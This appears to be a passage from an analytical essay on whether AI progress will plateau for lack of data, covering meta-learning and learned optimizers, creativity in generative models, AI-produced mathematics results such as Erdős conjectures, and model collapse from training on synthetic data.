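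Up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards the second. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer worse at new ones when the number of tasks was below a threshold, somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), and better when the number was above it. The amount of data and the variety of tasks are therefore separate inputs, and a developer can have plenty of one but too little of the other.

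The threshold also rose more slowly than the range of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks with 8 input numbers, 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. If the pattern continued, about 2 million tasks would be enough for 1,000 inputs. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

Weighted sums are far simpler than language, and Raventós and colleagues say that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks and count them, so nobody can say whether leading models are above or below a comparable threshold. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) proposes studying the question under more realistic conditions by training a transformer on many small, domain-specific datasets instead of one enormous collection. This would make it easier to keep test tasks out of the training data,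 which is hard to check when the text comes from the whole internet.

If the threshold result carries over to language, premise 3 overstates the data limit. Developers could improve learning from the same amount of text by choosing more varied material, and past a certain point they could stop adding new kinds of tasks.

### Learned optimizers

The most expensive test of meta-learning on record involved optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to a model's parameters. Most developers use hand-designed rules, such as Adam or its variant AdamW. A learned optimizer replaces the rule with a small neural network, which the outer loop adjusts based on how well models trained with it perform.

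Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) trained the optimizer described in *VeLO* for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips, using about 4,000 TPU-months in total. They could not collect training tasks from the internet the way one can collect text, so they generated them by combining different types of network, datasets and settings. They estimate that learning an update rule takes around 100 million times as much compute as most ordinary learning tasks.

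VeLO did well on small models. On all 83 test tasks, it needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned step size. It was more than four times as fast on about half of the tasks and more than sixteen times as fast on 14%. But it fell behind standard optimizers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs of more than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. Almost all of its training tasks had used models less than a twentieth of the size at which it began to fall behind.

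*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) independently tested VeLO against five common optimizers on four larger problems from a public benchmark, with less favourable results. Even with the other optimizers left at their default settings, VeLO did not consistently reach a lower loss or train faster. On ImageNet, its final training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam. VeLO also needed tuning after all, because its success depended on the number of training steps the user specified in advance. Rezk and colleagues suspect that the original test tasks were too similar to VeLO's training tasks, and that Adam alone was too weak a comparison.

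Later researchers cut the compute for the outer loop to 24 GPU-hours in *Celo* (2025) and 4.5 in *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026). VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months come to about 2.9 million chip-hours, roughly 650,000 times Celo2's total, though the chips differ.

Celo2 learned from only four tasks, in which a tiny network classifies images of 8 by 8 pixels. Three changes helped it work on other tasks. It rescales every update to a standard size, the user chooses the step size, and its training randomly rescales the parameters of the practice networks to imitate a wider range of tasks. Without this random rescaling of parameters, the loss on a small language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42. Celo2 remained stable on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of its practice tasks, and outperformed AdamW.

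*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) improved the outer loop further. Earlier outer loops always restarted the inner loop from scratch, so they used much of their compute on the easy early part of training. The new method often resumes from a saved state later in training, where learned optimizers tend to fail. It also makes the learned optimizer imitate a hand-designed one before letting it depart from that design. Training the optimizer this way took less than 7 GPU-hours.

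| Learned optimizer | Outer loop | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | 4,000 TPU-months | Fast on small models, poor above about 500 million parameters |
| Celo2 (2026) | 4.5 GPU-hours | Better than AdamW at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Celo2 with the improved outer loop (2026) | under 7 GPU-hours | Better than AdamW on every test, behind Muon at 1.3 billion parameters |

Muon, in the last row, is a recent optimizer that people designed. Moudgil and colleagues found that Celo2 and Muon performed almost identically on a model with 124 million parameters, with losses of 3.3559 and 3.3564, after they tuned one setting of Celo2 to match Muon's. Celo2 also uses Muon's central operation. Learned optimizers have thus roughly matched the best human designs, partly by building on them, but haven't clearly surpassed them.

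Much of the overhead has moved from the outer loop to the inner one. Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long per step as Adam and stores more numbers for each parameter. The optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) needed only 0.87 GPU-hours of outer-loop training. On a GPT-style language model, however, each step took 2.3 times as long as with Adam, although it used only about 17% more FLOP. The optimizer also stored 466 megabytes of data on past gradients, compared with 55 for Adam.

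### Learning rules for reinforcement learning

The case for discovered algorithms is stronger in reinforcement learning, where the standard rules may leave more room for improvement. These rules determine how a system changes after a good or bad result, and researchers developed them by hand over many years. In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that an outer loop had found rules that beat the hand-designed ones.

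One of these rules, Disco57, reached an average score of 13.86 on a standard set of Atari video games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule, according to a summary by davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The average covers only the middle half of the results, which limits the effect of extreme scores. Disco57 also worked on games that were not used to discover it, including NetHack, a complicated dungeon game. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did even better.

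Oh and colleagues expect that automated methods which "scale effectively with data and compute" may one day lead the design of such algorithms. This could support premise 3, because the discovery of better rules improves with more environments and compute, and so slows if either runs short. But the improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 shows that the method had not yet reached its limit.

The evidence comes from games, which take little compute to run and have exact scores. It doesn't show how much a discovered rule would improve reinforcement learning for language models. It is also unclear which kind of outer loop works best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the methods.

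### Models that keep learning after release

Most language models stop learning when their developer releases them. They can use what is in the prompt, but they lose it when the conversation ends. A model that updated its own parameters while working could keep what it learned, and developers would not have to put all knowledge into a single pre-training run.

Gurumurthy's *Meta-Learning* argues that learning to learn will be one of the next major uses of compute. Prompts cannot hold millions of lines of a company's code or decades of specialised literature, so a model has to absorb such material into its parameters. Developers can already do this by further training, called fine-tuning, but the results are fragile, and a model may lose old skills as it gains new ones. Gurumurthy proposes training models explicitly to be easy to adapt, as the MAML algorithm does on a small scale. To adapt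 to a company's software, for example, a model could hide parts of the code from itself and practise filling them in, then be tested on real bug fixes that were kept out of the practice material.

Running the inner loop for every customer takes a lot of compute, even though each customer needs little. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, needs about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to process a customer's million tokens of material once as a prompt. Three training passes over the same material, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, need 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training therefore saves compute once it replaces more than nine readings of the material. A provider can raise that threshold by storing the results of the first reading, though this takes up memory.

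Adapting the model once for each of a billion users would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the training compute of Grok 4. Storing a full copy of the model would also take 200 gigabytes per user. Developers can reduce this to about 2 gigabytes by changing only 1% of the parameters, but continual learning would still use chips that are also needed for training and inference.

The outer loop might take much less compute than serving all those users. Ten million practice adaptations of the same size would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 4% of Grok 4's training compute. Computing the gradient through a gradient could multiply this figure by a small number and still leave it feasible.

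Gurumurthy accepts the claim in premise 3 that learning to learn consumes compute, but he disagrees about what follows. He does not treat the need for compute as a drawback, because one of his criteria for a new scaling law is that a method can make productive use of more money, data or time. If pre-training gives little for each extra FLOP and adaptation gives a lot, moving compute from pre-training to adaptation speeds up progress even when the total stays the same. But Gurumurthy only predicts the gain from adaptation and offers no measurements of it. He also admits that searching through many lines of reasoning in parallel, another candidate for a new scaling law, often plateaus in current systems.

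### When the outer loop pays for itself

Defenders of meta-learning reply to premise 3 that the outer loop is a one-time expense. Let F be its cost, c the ordinary cost of learning one task, and r the fraction of that cost that remains with the improved learner. The number of later tasks needed to recover the expense is

n = F / (c × (1 − r))

Moudgil and colleagues put VeLO's outer loop at about ten times the compute of GPT-3, which is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows how much the answer depends on the tasks that follow:

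| Outer loop | Later tasks | Saving on each | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Small models, 10²⁰ FLOP each | 75% | 40,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Small models, 10²⁰ FLOP each | 5% | 600,000 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Runs the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each | 1% | 1 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Any | none | never |

The first row uses VeLO's fourfold speedup as reported, and the last reflects the findings of Rezk and colleagues. In the third row, even a saving of 0.6% would be enough to recover the compute spent on the outer loop. An outer loop of VeLO's size takes little compute by a leading developer's standards, but the resulting optimizer must work on the largest models, and VeLO did not. Rezk and colleagues note that only savings on new tasks count towards recovering the compute, because the outer loop has already solved the old ones.

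For the 2026 optimizers that took little compute to train, that compute (F) hardly matters, and the saving depends almost entirely on r, the running time relative to ordinary training. If a learned optimizer needs a fraction s of the usual steps and each step takes o times as long, then r = s × o. Celo2, with o = 1.3, saves time only if it needs less than 77% of the usual steps. If it needed half, it would save 35% of the time and make up for the 4.5 GPU-hours used to train it once it had replaced about 13 GPU-hours of ordinary training. The October 2026 optimizer, with o = 2.3 on a GPT-style model, saves time only if it needs less than 43% of the usual steps.

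The size of the practice tasks determines whether outer loops remain practical for bigger models. Suppose an outer loop needs 1,000 practice runs, each a hundredth of the size of the final run. It then uses ten times as much compute as the final run, which is more than any improvement to that run could save. If each practice run can be a millionth of the size, even 100,000 of them use only a tenth as much compute as the final run, so a saving of more than 10% on that run outweighs them. Celo2 shows that practice on tiny tasks can carry over to models a million times larger, but only for optimizers and only up to 1.3 billion parameters.

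The same calculation applies to data. Suppose an outer loop uses 10,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each, and a new task then needs 100 examples instead of 1,000. The outer loop has used 10 million examples and saves 900 on each new task, so it takes about 11,000 new tasks to save as many examples as it used. In a field with only 5,000 further tasks to learn, it would use more data than it saved. If researchers can generate the practice tasks from data they already have, as Kirsch and colleagues did, the outer loop saves data from the first new task.

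Publishing what an outer loop produces makes it easier to offset the compute it took, because others can use the results without running the loop again. Google released VeLO's code and the trained optimizer, and Oh and colleagues published the parameters of Disco103.

Even if a learned optimizer saves as much compute as its own training used, a one-time saving does not keep the growth rate up. An optimizer that halved the compute needed for every training run would double effective compute once, which is worth about three and a half months of progress when effective compute is growing tenfold a year. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, meta-learning would have to cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.6 every year to make up the difference. Learned optimizers have achieved nothing close to this. The best ones of 2026 are about as good as Muon, which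 people designed in 2024.

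## Whether generative models can go beyond their training data

Premise 3 applies to creative generative models as well as to learning to learn. A model that learns only from recorded data may seem able to produce only what those data contain, so a shortage of data would limit what it can invent as well as what it can learn. Whether this follows depends on what counts as creative and on how models produce new things.

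### What a data limit would forbid

A creative output has to be valuable as well as new, because producing something new is easy. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, while 300 trillion tokens of text contain at most 3 × 10¹⁴ such sequences. Almost all possible sequences are therefore new, but very few of them make sense.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in an analogy or a pun. Exploratory creativity produces something new within existing rules, such as a new logic puzzle. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as mathematicians did when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries.

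A fixed stock of data leaves much room for combining. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, far more than anyone has examined. Exploring needs even less data, but it takes compute to search the possibilities. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and allow more games than people will ever play. A data limit is most plausible for transforming, because human writing contains few examples of successful changes to the rules, and prediction training does little to make a model propose new ones. This makes transformation unlikely but not impossible, and people rarely manage it either.

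Training data do set one firm limit, because recombining existing text cannot reveal the result of an experiment that nobody has run, unless the result follows from something already known.

### How a model produces something new

The simplest source of novelty is sampling. The program that runs a language model picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. Over a few hundred tokens, these choices produce a text that probably appears nowhere in the training data. The text usually makes sense because the model has learned which tokens fit together.

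For images, there is a detailed theory of how this works. Image generators of the kind called diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. During training, the network sees real images with noise added and learns which way to change each pixel to get back to the original. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a network which learned this perfectly would not be creative at all. For a finite set of training images, the ideal direction of change is

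s(x) = Σ Wᵢ(x) × (a × yᵢ − x) / (1 − a²)

where x is the noisy image, the yᵢ are the training images, a falls from 1 to 0 as noise increases, and Wᵢ(x) is the probability that x is a noisy version of yᵢ. Each training image pulls x towards itself. The closer x gets to one of them, the more probable that image becomes as the source and the harder it pulls, until x turns into a copy of it.

Unlike this ideal, real networks change each pixel based only on its neighbourhood, and they treat every part of the image alike, so a patch learned in one corner can reappear anywhere. Different parts of the picture then move towards pieces of different training images, forming a mosaic. If a picture had 16 patches and each could come from any of 1,000 images, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible mosaics, although the need for neighbouring patches to match would rule out most of them.

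Kamb and Ganguli used this theory to calculate images directly from the training set and compared them with those that trained networks produced from the same noise. On four sets of small images, the calculation typically accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in the output of the best-matched network. The theory also explains why such models draw people with the wrong number of limbs, because late in the process each patch depends only on its immediate surroundings. For networks with attention, which connects distant parts of a picture, the figure fell to 77%. Large image generators generally use attention, so the theory only partly covers them.

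This is combination in Boden's sense. Every patch comes from the data, but the patches can be arranged in so many ways that a model would not run out of arrangements even if training images were scarce. Making the arrangement good as a whole is harder, as the extra limbs show.

Search addresses that problem. A model generates many candidates, and a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, keeps those that work. The model then supplies the novelty and the verifier establishes at least part of the value. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

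1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. Its best output can therefore be much better than its typical output, and producing it requires more compute but no new training data.

### Next-token training and planning

Ordinary language-model training may still waste much of the creative potential of the data. This is hard to test on jokes or research ideas, because nobody can be sure what is new to a model trained on most of the internet. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses small artificial tasks. One imitates puns such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects two unrelated words, so the writer has to choose it first even though it comes last. In the artificial version, a hidden table assigns children to parents, and the model is trained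 on triplets that list two children and then their shared parent. It must then produce new triplets that fit the table.

The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. Suppose a model writes 100 triplets, of which 40 copy the training data and 10 are wrong. If 20 of the remaining 50 are repeats, the score is 0.3.

The efficient method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. With m parents and n children each, a model needs roughly m × n examples to learn this method. But a model that predicts one token at a time sees both children before it has to name the parent, so it can look up the parent they share and never learns to plan. It then has to learn which children belong together pair by pair, which takes roughly m × n² examples. For 10 parents with 100 children each, that is 100,000 examples instead of 1,000.

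The experiments supported this reasoning. When a 2-billion-parameter language model learned to predict several tokens at once, its score rose nearly fivefold on tasks that required finding connections, and it copied less. Diffusion models for text scored up to five times as high as ordinary models of similar size. Adding a string of random characters to the start of each training example also helped, and let a model give varied answers even when it always chose the most probable token.

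These results show that one training method uses data inefficiently, not that models' creativity is limited. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows, and the gap shows that a different method can get more from the same data. The tasks are also tiny. On news summaries, the gain in variety was slight and did not appear in smaller models. The experiments did not cover reinforcement learning, long reasoning or any task in which the rules change.

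### How similar the outputs are

Language models tend to give similar answers even when a question has many good ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

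The effect is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original experiment, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so a real excess remains. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated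 answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Both teams found that answers concentrate on a few favourites. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but dropped the responses they received because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

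When prompts asked for startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious choice, the most common idea accounted for about 35% of the answers that could be classified, down from 48%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

Sameness matters to the plateau argument mainly because it wastes search. If a model makes a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. If the hundred attempts amount to only five different ideas, the chance is about 5%. Developers can then use far more compute without exploring many more ideas. But unusual answers do appear in the samples, so the evidence doesn't show that models can't produce them.

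### Search in mathematics

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was an early system that combined a language model with a verifier. The model wrote programs, the verifier ran and scored them, and the best ones went back to the model as starting points. AlphaEvolve extended this approach in 2025. *From AGI to ASI*, also from Google DeepMind, credits AlphaEvolve with faster matrix multiplication algorithms and improvements to circuits in production chips.

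Such systems need a problem whose solutions a computer can score, but most open problems in mathematics call for a proof. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, makes a similar search possible for these problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), five AI models tried to prove or disprove 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures difficult enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All of them were still open in August 2026, so the models had no known solution to memorise. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 of compute and 72 hours.

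| Model and attempts | Conjectures solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, benchmark run | 2 of 68 | about $20,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 5 of 68 | over $220,000 |
| Four other models, benchmark run | 0 of 68 each | up to $300 per conjecture |

GPT-6 Astra was an OpenAI model that had not yet been released. Counting failed attempts, its two solutions in the benchmark run cost about $10,000 each, and its five solutions across all attempts cost more than $44,000 each. The successful attempts, including repeat solutions of the same conjectures, cost about $4,600 in total. About 98% of the money therefore went to failed attempts, including 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures.

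One of the five had been open since 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, which GPT-6 Astra disproved.

The scores may understate what the models can do, because a correct idea doesn't count until the model has written it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI result on another Erdős problem, whose 18-page proof took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a theorem missing from the Lean library.

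Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October, all written by an unreleased model.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The average result took as much compute as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, but that some of the best-known ones, including a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not.

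Experts have checked only part of this collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. These 17 are about 2% of the collection, but independent experts had barely begun to read it, so the share with errors may be higher. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, and according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), they called publication the start of a process. Claims such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, should count as unconfirmed. The Erdős results are better supported, because Epoch links to Lean proofs of them.

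A result that Anthropic announced in August has had more scrutiny. The Riemann hypothesis states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them, and an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude raised the figure to more than 66%. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that the person who set the task had no mathematical training. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, divided the work among about sixty copies and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, a formal version passed the Lean proof checker, and a separate proof by another method reached the same bounds.

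The strongest version of the data limit, that a model can only reproduce what people already know, is therefore false in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) had already called earlier results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Models may still depend on people for the ideas they combine.

### Whose ideas they are

A proof can be new without containing a new idea. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results that it said resolved or substantially advanced open problems. According to its press release, the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

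Credit for another result is also disputed. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had worked on the same approach for about a year with AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had posted proofs for related equations the day before. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from what he had typed into its coding agent. A Lean version of the proof exists, but in late September experts were still reviewing the result and checking whether the Lean statement matches the mathematical claim.

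Such cases show that the novelty of a result has to be judged separately from the novelty of the ideas behind it. A proof of an open conjecture is a new result even if every technique in it came from a recent paper, and by Boden's definition an unfamiliar combination of those techniques is creative. For premise 3, who deserves credit matters less than whether models depend on recent human ideas. If models can only combine such ideas, AI progress in mathematics will follow the pace of human research, but it can go faster if models can build on their own results.

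The Erdős solutions offer some early evidence on this point. GPT-6 Astra produced six disproofs of one conjecture and four proofs of another. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought each set contained three distinct arguments, so the model was not just repeating one line of reasoning. But they also warn that even a famous open problem may need only a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. None of these results clearly changes the rules of a field, so they are much stronger evidence of combination and exploration than of transformation.

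### Which limit binds first

More text does not seem to be the most urgent need in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra went from two solutions to five with more attempts and larger budgets, without further training. But the four other models failed in all 272 of their attempts at the same budget. Search could not make up for a weaker model, so the data and compute that went into training still matter.

When a capable model has a reliable verifier, compute limits what it can solve. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. If harder problems had a success rate of 0.03%, the cost would be $1 million. Premise 3 is therefore right that this kind of creativity uses one of the two inputs, but that input is compute for running models, which can grow even when the supply of text does not.

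Outside mathematics and code, the verifier is usually weaker than the generator. If one candidate in 1,000 is good, and a checker accepts 99% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones, it will accept about one good candidate and ten bad ones from every 1,000. About 91% of what it accepts is therefore wrong, and generating more candidates doesn't lower that share. The proof checker Lean almost never accepts a false proof, but no comparable test exists for a historical explanation or a business plan. In chemistry or medicine, experiments can provide the test, but faster chips don't reduce the time and money they take. If each test costs $10,000, finding the one good candidate in 1,000 may cost $10 million, even if generating the candidates cost very little.

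Even in mathematics, people have to check answers that lack a formal proof. OpenAI attempted ten research problems and says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In a later round of the project, thirty referees assessed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade. Each new system would need the same kind of review.

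Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this limit when they gave groups of AI agents a topic in optimisation or physical science, the relevant papers and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the researchers estimated a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they could not say how much of the rest was correct or new. They conclude that the bottleneck is now reviewing results rather than producing them.

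A verifier also needs a question to start from. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder than answering it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. That judgement still depends on people, whose number and reading speed grow far more slowly than compute.

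## Training on machine-generated data and experience

A proof that passes a checker can serve as training data for the next model. If models can produce useful training data, developers can use compute to produce more data, and the fixed stock of human writing limits AI much less than premise 2 suggests. The usual objection is that models get worse when they train on the output of other models.

### How model collapse happens

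Researchers call this deterioration model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024. As *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) recounts, they concluded that it is inevitable when each generation trains only on synthetic data, meaning data from a model or simulator. The process is a loop:

1. Train a first model on real data.
2. Have it write a new dataset.
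3. Train a second model on that dataset alone.
4. Repeat with the second model, then the third, and so on.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) names three errors that build up when each model is trained on the previous model's output. A finite sample misses some of what the previous model could have written, the next model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training may not find the best parameters.

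The first of these errors alone can make rare cases vanish. Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 describes a rare disease, and a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case all later models will lack it too. The chance that the disease has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

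Errors also accumulate in the remaining data. Suppose each generation of a model estimates people's average height from n measurements, then generates n new measurements around that estimate for the next generation. If individual heights have variance σ², each round adds a sampling error with variance σ²/n, so the total error has variance t × σ²/n after t generations. The damage is worse if each generation must also estimate how much heights vary. As *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) points out, the size of each new error then depends on an estimate that already contains errors.

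### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed one step of the loop in 2024. They kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, instead of replacing it. In the example, the rare disease can no longer vanish, because the original document stays in the collection. The estimate of height also drifts much less. By generation t, the newest measurements make up only 1/t of the data, so their error counts for 1/t as much and adds only 1/t² as much variance. The total is

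σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.645 × σ²/n:

| Generations | Error variance if data are replaced | Error variance if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

(The unit is σ²/n.)

Accumulation is closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete their archives of human text. But according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and stability also depends on how good the first model was and how much real data remains.

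Researchers have not settled how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% changes the outcome qualitatively. But in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors kept accumulating when fresh real data made up 10% of each round. The two results may be compatible, because an error can have an upper limit and still be large. Errors can also pass from one generation to the next through the parameters. *SIGMA* (2026) therefore tests language models that inherit the previous generation's parameters, a setup it describes as closer to practice, separately from models that restart from the same base each time.

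Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a trillion synthetic tokens could cause collapse even if adding them improved the model. A developer who has run out of human text can't add more, so the relevant comparison for the plateau argument is with a model trained on no extra data.

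Some synthetic text will enter training data even if developers don't want it. Stanford HAI cites an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has generated just over half of new online content since January 2025. The effect on the diversity of text is harder to establish. *Future of AI Models* (Satharasi and Iyengar, 2025) found that English Wikipedia articles have become more alike since 2013, but the trend began before the public had access to large language models, so these models can't explain all of it.

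### Synthetic text in pre-training

Many experiments on collapse use small models or simplified mathematics. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested a single round of synthetic data under more realistic conditions. They trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Some of the synthetic text was web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers. The rest was new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages.

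| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly higher loss |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Higher loss |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

Training worked best when rewritten text made up about 30% of the data. Text from a generator with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but a generator with 70 billion brought no further gain and sometimes gave worse results.

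Producing synthetic text this way takes little compute. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter generator uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to write a token and about as much to process a token of the original page. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on the new token takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so producing it adds about 5% to the training compute. If a fivefold to tenfold speed-up held for the largest models, it would postpone a shortage of text by two to three years.

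The gains in practice may be smaller. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and rewriting a messy page has some of the same effect as filtering. Leading developers already filter their text, so they have less to gain from rewriting it. Synthetic text also became less attractive as the models grew. The study covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show what happens after several.

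Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds no definitive evidence yet that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training. It reports that mixing synthetic and real data can speed up training fivefold to tenfold but has not surpassed real data in final performance. Kang and colleagues are more optimistic. Their fitted curves predict a lower loss floor for almost every mixture than for web text alone, though no one has observed these floors.

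Training on synthetic data alone has worked best for small models and narrow tasks. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) introduced SynthLLM, a method that turns web documents into training material for mathematics. According to Stanford HAI, models trained entirely on its output achieve strong results but trail the leading models. The AI Index finds better evidence that synthetic data helps after pre-training, for example in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

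### Where new information comes from

On its own, a model can make what it knows easier to learn, for example by rewriting a confusing page. It can also work out consequences that nobody has written down, such as the solutions to new exercises. Any other information has to come from outside the model.

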